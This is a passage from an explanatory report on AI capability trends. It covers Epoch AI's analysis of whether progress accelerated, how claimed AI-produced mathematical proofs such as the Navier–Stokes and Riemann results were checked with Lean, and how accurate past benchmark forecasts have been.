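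If two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3 and both have a slope of 2, a model whose ability rises from 2 to 3 will go from 88% to 98% on the easier one and from 12% to 50% on the harder one. The same gain in ability might look like a slowdown to someone who saw only the easier benchmark and a breakthrough to someone who saw only the harder one.

The method has weaknesses that matter for detecting trend breaks. A single number can't describe a model fully. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test involving images. Epoch AI also changes the mix of benchmarks, and added seven to the index around the start of July 2026. The spacing of the scale depends on the assumed S-curve. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and a different curve might have produced a different ratio.

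### One line or two

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a break in the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It uses only the 17 models, out of 149, that set a new record when they were released. It fits one straight line to these records, then two connected straight segments, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. The segments fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. Progress was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a speed-up of 85% that Epoch AI's summary gives as 90%.

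Two segments will always fit at least as well as one line, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. Epoch AI therefore used two standard measures that penalise extra adjustable numbers, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), where lower scores are better. Adding the second segment reduced the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. For someone who began with no preference, the drop in BIC corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of two segments, which is decent evidence but well short of proof. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random 2,000 times, two segments scored better about 80% of the time on the BIC and 90% on the AIC.

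The same kind of resampling shows how much the estimates depend on which models are included. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. That timing counts somewhat against the view that reasoning models caused the break.

This may be partly because the two segments have to meet. If the record jumped in September, the best-fitting join will come earlier, to give the second segment time to climb. But conventional models may also have started improving faster on their own. In the data Epoch AI published in September 2026, the conventional record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds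 for reasoning models, though these rates are rough because individual scores are uncertain by several points.

The size of the break also depends on which models are included. The September analysis left out models from before 2023 and fitted separate lines to conventional and reasoning models. The lines rose 6 points a year for conventional models and 14 for reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. Starting with GPT-4, which had few serious rivals for a year, makes the conventional line flatter.

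A method that looks for breaks in a trend will also find some that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. In the real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 they had set as their threshold.

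Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a harder test, judging curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of a series, checks their predictions for the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly bending curves also predicted well, so a gradual acceleration remains possible.

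The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. These three are also not fully independent, because FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index.

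### The case of o1 and o3

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The full version of o1 then scored between 25% and 32%, depending on how much reasoning it did. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5% when the model used 172 times as much computation.

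The rise looks less abrupt when compared with the scores of specialised programs, which had already reached 55.5% in that year's ARC contest, on a different set of hidden puzzles. OpenAI had also included many of the public practice puzzles in the preview model's training data. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting. That is still ten times GPT-4o's score, so the jump doesn't depend on the preview model's result.

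Test-time compute clearly contributed, but it's hard to say how much. Multiplying it by 172 raised the preview's score by 12 points, whereas the preview's lower-compute setting already beat GPT-4o by 71 points. On the AIME, o1's single attempts beat GPT-4o's average of 12% by 62 points, and a vote among 64 attempts added nine more. In both cases, repeating the work many times explains only a small part of the improvement. But even one attempt by a reasoning model uses far more tokens than an ordinary answer, and the effects of training and compute can't be neatly separated because the training taught the model to use the compute.

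On the ECI, the change took a few months to stand out. Epoch AI's line for conventional models has an upper limit of about 137.7 in mid-September 2024, and o1-mini, released that month with o1-preview, scored 136.6, so it could reasonably have been seen as just a good release. By December the upper limit was 139.2, and o1 scored 142.7. Two months later GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch AI counts as conventional, scored only 137.6.

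The estimates in Ho and colleagues' paper allow a rough calculation of what this was worth in training compute. Within a family of similarly trained models, they find that ability rises by *k* each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one, with an average *k* of 0.168. On their scale o1 scores 2.28 at its high setting and GPT-4o scores 1.77. The equivalent increase in training compute is therefore

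exp((2.28 − 1.77) / 0.168) ≈ 21

so a model trained in the old way would have needed about 21 times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1. Compared with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger conventional model, the figure is about six. Neither is precise. The value of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts the GPT-4o comparison anywhere from 13 to 70. The calculation also credits training with gains that came from longer answers.

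A few people had described the method in advance. When Noam Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote publicly about generalising the techniques that let poker and Go programs spend longer computing each move. He suggested that paying 1,000 times as much for an answer might be worth it for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to check their work, make plans and search through possible solutions. This is close to what OpenAI announced three months later. But both men had worked at the company, and neither gave a probability or a benchmark score.

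Most of the numerical forecasts from these years were only about scores. Participants in the Hypermind contest and the XPT predicted how high a result would go, and could be right without any view on how developers would achieve it. Extending a trend line doesn't require such a view either. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the index as it stood at the start of September 2024, deliberately choosing the worst moment, and its predictions for the following year were only slightly too low. Someone who didn't know reasoning models were coming could therefore have forecast the index reasonably well for that year.

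### A test for a trend break

A claim that progress has broken from its trend is much more convincing if it meets four conditions.

1. **Several measures show it.** They should have different questions and different ways of marking, with at least one that gives partial credit, so that the break isn't the 20-step arithmetic in another form. The late-2024 break passes for mathematics and programming. For work that software can't easily mark, there is little evidence either way.

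2. **It appears at equal cost.** Testers should compare the new model with the old one at the same spending per question, including repeated attempts by the old model. This is where the case for late 2024 is weakest. The ECI takes no account of price or speed, so some of its acceleration may come from developers spending more on each answer.

3. **Somebody fixed the trend beforehand.** A line drawn after the event can always be given a bend in a convenient place. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis provides a line for the next such test. It projects a score of 169.9 for the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3 for a new record-setting model. A record above 176.3 would suggest another acceleration, though even with no change in the trend about one record in 20 should land that high.

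4. **Later models stay on the new path.** One strong model may be a lucky release, and the old trend may catch up with it. In early 2025 it was unclear whether this would happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls placing many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which turned out to be too low.

The data from 2026 are the best evidence on whether the faster rate lasted, because they arrived after Epoch AI had estimated it. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on the index rose by 7.4 points, or about 15 a year. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year, it would have risen by about four. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by mid-August, which left the record two points below the line but still inside its interval.

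The next claimed break may be harder for outsiders to test. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal. Other researchers can check whether the change lasts once those models or their successors are on sale, but they can't yet check the cost of the answers or rerun the tests.

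## How a claimed landmark result is checked

Outsiders can check a proof produced by a company's private model because they need only the proof, whereas rerunning a benchmark requires access to the model. Even if the proof is correct, someone still has to establish that the problem was open, that the proof answers the question mathematicians had in mind, and how much of the work the AI system did. The claims made in 2025 and 2026 ran into problems on different checks.

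### Grading the olympiad

The main difficulty in checking the gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO was grading, because the organisers had kept the problems secret until the contest. Both companies scored exactly at the gold cutoff, so one lost point would have meant silver.

The IMO coordinators who grade the human contestants also graded Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who graded each solution separately and had to agree on its score. It also published the solutions so that anyone could check the grading. OpenAI's arrangement was weaker than Google DeepMind's, mainly because a company that runs its own grading can withhold a bad result.

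Companies have also reported perfect scores of 42 points on the 2026 problems. A system with that score could lose a few points and still win gold in most years, so a gold medal depends less on generous grading than it did in 2025. But a single wrongly awarded point would make the claim of a perfect score false, and without outside graders, readers have only the company's word for it.

### Whether the problem was open

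In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose catalogue listed the problems as open, replied that this meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but the claim was about new mathematics. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because the proofs were correct.

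The Erdős unit distance conjecture was a much safer target. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and so many people had since worked on the question that a published answer would almost certainly have been noticed. Understanding AI describes OpenAI's May 2026 result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

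The proof was 18 pages long, short enough for specialists to read in the usual way. The later Lean version averages about 67,000 lines for each of those pages. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), this kind of ratio is called the "de Bruijn factor", and formalising a major proof used to take a team of volunteers.

Part of the length probably comes from background material. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Eom Sang-il explains that Google's AlphaProof, which works in Lean, was slow because it couldn't cite theorems others had proved, as a mathematician can, unless they were in Lean's library, and had to prove the rest from scratch.

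### What a Lean check establishes

Some claims are easy to check without a proof assistant such as Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture implied that a certain kind of polynomial map never sends two different points to the same place, and the counterexample is a map of that kind that does. A student with algebra software could check it in an afternoon by calculating one determinant, confirming that it is a nonzero constant, and evaluating the map at two points.

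Lean helps check proofs that run to hundreds of pages. The user writes both the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

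The kernel's approval isn't enough by itself. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes what it leaves out, and a careful reviewer would do roughly the following:

1. Compile all the code and run the kernel on it.
2. List the axioms the proof uses. Mathlib, Lean's main library, relies on three standard ones. A file can declare others, and an extra axiom may simply assume the hard part of the theorem.
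3. Look for "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof with only a warning, and for commands that hand part of the checking to the compiler.
4. Compare the formal theorem with the original problem. This takes a person who understands both.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0 if the user has declared both as natural numbers. Someone who forgets this may write a theorem that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove.

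A proof that passes all four steps may still be a rediscovery, since a Lean check does not show who came up with it. The check also does not establish that a paper published alongside the code is correct, a limitation that mattered for OpenAI's most prominent result.

### Navier–Stokes: the code and the paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether motion that starts smoothly can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The institute offers $1 million for each. Its official text lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles the problem. The motion always stays smooth under statements A and B, but can break down under C and D. For C and D, the solver may apply a smooth outside force.

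*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem description. In the claimed solution, a fluid starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. A shrinking vortex then spins at a speed that grows without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. OpenAI released the paper together with Lean code.

Checking that the code compiles is a useful first filter. According to Kevin Buzzard on Lean Zulip, an earlier Navier–Stokes claim failed within hours because the Lean code its author had posted as evidence didn't compile. OpenAI's code compiled, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it was not a translation of the original paper.

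A Lean proof can compile even when the informal argument it was meant to check is wrong. Suppose someone wants to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The theorem is true but the factorisation is wrong. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have gone on believing the faulty argument.

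OpenAI's paper and code differ in subtler ways. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. A pressure estimate also differs, and the code proves it in another way. Astra found the first mismatch in less than three and a half minutes when given the lemma and asked to look for discrepancies, so OpenAI could have run the same comparison before publishing.

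Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem looks secure, but the paper needs the same refereeing as any other. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about translating every possible text, so it doesn't stop experts from comparing the paper with the code.

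A stronger result may replace this one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that the motion can break down with no outside force. The proof came with about 600,000 lines of Lean code. But when *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared that month, nobody had checked the proof independently, and its numerical part was still unpublished.

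### The October manuscripts and the withheld proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more mathematics than specialists could referee in months. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* gives a total of 722 research papers, while Understanding AI gives 706 significant results. The totals may differ because papers and results are different units.

Mathematicians have been checking the release result by result, so its status varies from one result to another. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several people who wrote their own Lean versions of results in the release. Joris Roos, for example, formalised an estimate from harmonic analysis by following OpenAI's argument, and Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication to other number systems.

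The same paper shows how a label can mislead. Calderón's problem asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object determine how well each part of the inside conducts. OpenAI's published Lean proof shows that the answer can be no for one class of very irregular materials. It doesn't cover the theorem in the paper's title, which says that the answer is yes for smooth materials. A reader who saw "Calderón" and "Lean-verified" together could easily think that Lean had checked the theorem in the title.

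Mathematicians have also tested results by finding simpler proofs. The best example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. His zeta function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, those other points all have real part 1/2, which would limit how irregularly the primes can be distributed. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved a weaker "quasi-Riemann" version and, separately, that related functions have none of the especially troublesome zeros known as Landau–Siegel zeros.

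According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, several people had posted shorter proofs of the Landau–Siegel result by 5 November. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one through conversations with Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, reduced the argument to three pages with the help of AI models. A number theorist can read three pages in a morning and would understand the result better from them than from a Lean certificate.

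Outsiders can't make these checks when a company withholds the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have shown that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation, but it did not release the 1,147-page argument. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the argument is correct before anyone publishes it. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) describes part of the result as formalised in Lean, but outsiders can't assess a formal proof without reading and running it.

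Even if the proof is right, the Yang–Mills claim would not fully answer the Millennium problem, because OpenAI claimed only that the theory exists. The Clay Institute also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

On 1 December, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* carried a report that a newer claim, OpenAI's 24 November proof of the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, was also not yet fully verified.

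### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's announcement on 20 November consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he called a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages unreadable. He later apologised for a joke about the page count, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the line count is the safer measure of length.

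The code was too long for anyone to read the proof, but its length hardly affected the most delicate part of the check, which was whether the formal theorem matched the original problem. That depends on the statement and its definitions, which are short. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described well before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not choose a convenient version. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the one in Mathlib.

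According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log showing that all 175,187 files in the proof compiled and that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Reviewers also converted the proof into a plain data file and ran other checkers on that, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) names two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

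According to the Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November, and the extra checks completed by the next day had found no errors, though a few were still running. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and also found no errors. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that by the end of the month another team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and also called it correct.

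This is about as strong as evidence of correctness gets. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% confident while others were still checking the code, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The later checks should have raised his confidence. They also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the even broader conjectures with similar names.

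Mathematicians have been much slower to understand the Riemann proof. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that the quasi-Riemann proof relied largely on ideas people had already "toyed with", but his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was quite different. If he is right, it may be a new method as well as a landmark result, but mathematicians will need a readable version to find out. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

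Alessandro Masullo, whose doctoral thesis Conrad supervised, released his own incomplete 900-page proof, written without AI, on the same day. Conrad considers the proof credible and free of major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't fit to submit, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, a human proof of the hypothesis will have appeared at almost the same time, though this wouldn't change what Claude and Alpöge achieved.

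### Dividing the credit

By his own account, Alpöge did a substantial part of the mathematics. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

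Outsiders can't verify this division of labour. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, and the Lean code contains no record of who suggested what. He also has conflicting incentives, because as a mathematician he might want to claim more of the credit, and as an Anthropic employee he might want to give more of it to the company's product.

An earlier result better shows what Claude could do with less direction. In August, a research version found that more than 67.25% of the zeros covered by the hypothesis lie on the line. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* credits the argument to the model. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the hypothesis itself. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. Within about three months, the same line of models went from this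 partial result to the whole theorem, though with an expert guiding the second effort.

OpenAI's staff had a different role in the Navier–Stokes result. They gave separate groups of agents the statements to prove or disprove. After about 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start. On this account, the staff supplied no mathematical ideas of their own, but they chose where to use an enormous amount of computation after seeing which problem looked promising.

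OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour of two solved Millennium problems prompted its effort. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that the company took up the problem after learning what method he and Alpöge were using on a related one, and OpenAI denied the allegations. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Even a vague rumour is valuable to a research team, since it is evidence that a problem is within reach.

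Both groups also drew on work by earlier mathematicians. Quanta Magazine credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the approach of applying an outside force. By 2023, without using computers, the pair had made a viscosity-free version of the equations break down.

### What counts as "solved by AI"

The Clay Institute's rules give little guidance on checking a claimed proof. They require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. In December its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Even if a journal had published the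 proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have considered an award before November 2028. It may not have to consider one for Navier–Stokes soon, because OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids most of the attribution problem because the model works alone. But this approach would have missed the Riemann proof, which a person and a model produced together in about six weeks.

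People who write forecasting questions have to choose between such standards, and the choice can determine how a question resolves. The table shows the status as of early December 2026.

| What the question requires | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody announces a solution found with AI | Yes | Yes |
| The Lean code proves the official statement | Probably | Yes, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |
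| Mathematicians have accepted a full written proof | No | No |
| The AI worked without mathematical direction from a person | Arguably | No |
| The Clay Institute has awarded the prize | No | No |

The fourth row would cause the most arguments. A question that requires an AI to solve a problem "autonomously" needs to specify whether people may choose the problem, suggest an approach, pass ideas between agents or stop unpromising attempts. It also needs to require a log of the prompts, since a finished proof doesn't show whether people did any of these things.

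## How accurate forecasts of benchmark scores have been

People rarely argue over what counts as "solved" in a benchmark forecast, because the question can specify a score, a date and a website where the result will appear. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2019, and many of the deadlines have passed. Most of the forecasts were too low, some by a few points and one by a factor of four.

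### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. The 111 questions had deadlines ranging from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared those answers with the crowd's forecasts.

The forecasts showed no bias overall, but they were biased in some categories of question. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on particular topics. Its forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

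Prieto doubts that the overestimates reveal much about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on how fast a field is growing. The benchmark questions measure AI progress more directly, and the crowd underestimated that progress.

The forecasts were only modestly informative. On the scale Prieto used, spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and higher is better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, and about 30% scored zero or below. The average for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about quantities was 2.17. When the crowd expected too much, it was often badly wrong. Outcomes fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th percentile and its median. If the ranges were well calibrated, outcomes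 would fall between those two points four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

Older forecasts show little sign that people underestimated AI progress. Prieto cites an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. A smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 showed no bias.

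### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

When Steinhardt's Hypermind contest began in August 2021, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had predicted a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but models reached that level about three years early.

On MMLU, the crowd expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the crowd's distribution. The other two forecasts were closer. The crowd expected 73.0% on the video benchmark, which was slightly too low, and 70.4% on a benchmark of images altered to make the model misclassify them, which was too high. Those results were towards the edges of the crowd's range, but the crowd had given them a reasonable amount of probability.

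The size of the MATH error depends on the last-day result, which came from Google's Minerva model. Without it, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. The late timing does not excuse the forecasters, because they had given almost no probability to a jump this large at any point in the year.

Other forecasters were also too cautious about MATH. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The group thought there was about a three-in-four chance that the record in 2026 would still be below 50.3%, the score reached in 2022. Its software didn't have Hypermind's limit on the width of a forecast, so that limit can't explain the error. Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

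Steinhardt suspected, on anecdotal evidence, that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so his median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar and a little more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters had another month and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning. Their range for MATH was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. In July their median for MMLU had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

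The rules also affected the MATH result. The paper that reported 69.6% also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method used training data the question didn't allow. If its score had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too low instead of slightly too high. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, but that score wouldn't have counted even before the deadline, because the question ruled out calculators.

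### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

XPT participants forecast the best scores in 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. All three results were higher than they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, and superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. These average 30% for experts and 12% for superforecasters. The institute's averages, 24.6% and 9.7%, are lower because they also include forecasts about the olympiad gold medal.

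These figures are probably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the experts did not do badly. Events with a one-in-four chance happen often, and three modest misses in the same direction are only weak evidence of bias when the scores tend to rise together. The superforecasters' record is harder to defend, because they gave two of the three outcomes less than a one-in-ten chance.

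The superforecasters' first forecasts were worse. Early in the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only a few points above what Minerva had just scored. They apparently hadn't seen Minerva's result, and raised their forecasts considerably in later rounds. The experts' final median for MATH was 80%.

One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. If others who knew the score early did answer, part of the experts' advantage came from inside information.

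The experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

The climate questions may help explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected almost twice as much carbon dioxide removal from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were more than 30 times too high. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about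 climate technology.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than predicting no change or extending the trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median was more accurate than predicting no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

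### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest's respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and their medians were much closer than Hypermind's had been. Epoch AI gives the results:

- On RE-Bench, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. This benchmark has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is the work of a human expert.
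- On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.
- On OSWorld, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.
- On Cybench, which uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.
- On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly because the survey happened to attract a suitable mix of people who answered before and after OpenAI announced o3's results. The announcement came while the survey was open, and the record went from 2% to about 25%. The median among people who answered before it was around 30% below the final result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was around 10% too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 138 forecasters from before o3 and 275 from after it.

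OpenAI measured the 25% FrontierMath score itself, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's measurement, which gave o3 at most 18.7%. The later respondents therefore started from a figure that was too high for the test they were forecasting. The answer key also had errors, and on the corrected problems the 2025 record would have been above 40.7%, which would have made the median forecast too low.

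The RE-Bench result may understate what models could do in 2025. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher. Some respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible score.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because it estimated that 5% to 10% were faulty and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. That explanation became more likely when OpenAI later found faulty tests in at least 16% of the set. A model that solved every problem correctly might then have scored only about 84%, unless it passed some of the faulty tests by recalling the expected solutions from training.

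Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range and everyone was forecasting the same five results.

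People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate on these benchmarks than people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Several well-known forecasters with short timelines did well. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third out of 413. At the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. Vollmer's worst benchmark forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench, and all three of these forecasts were too high.

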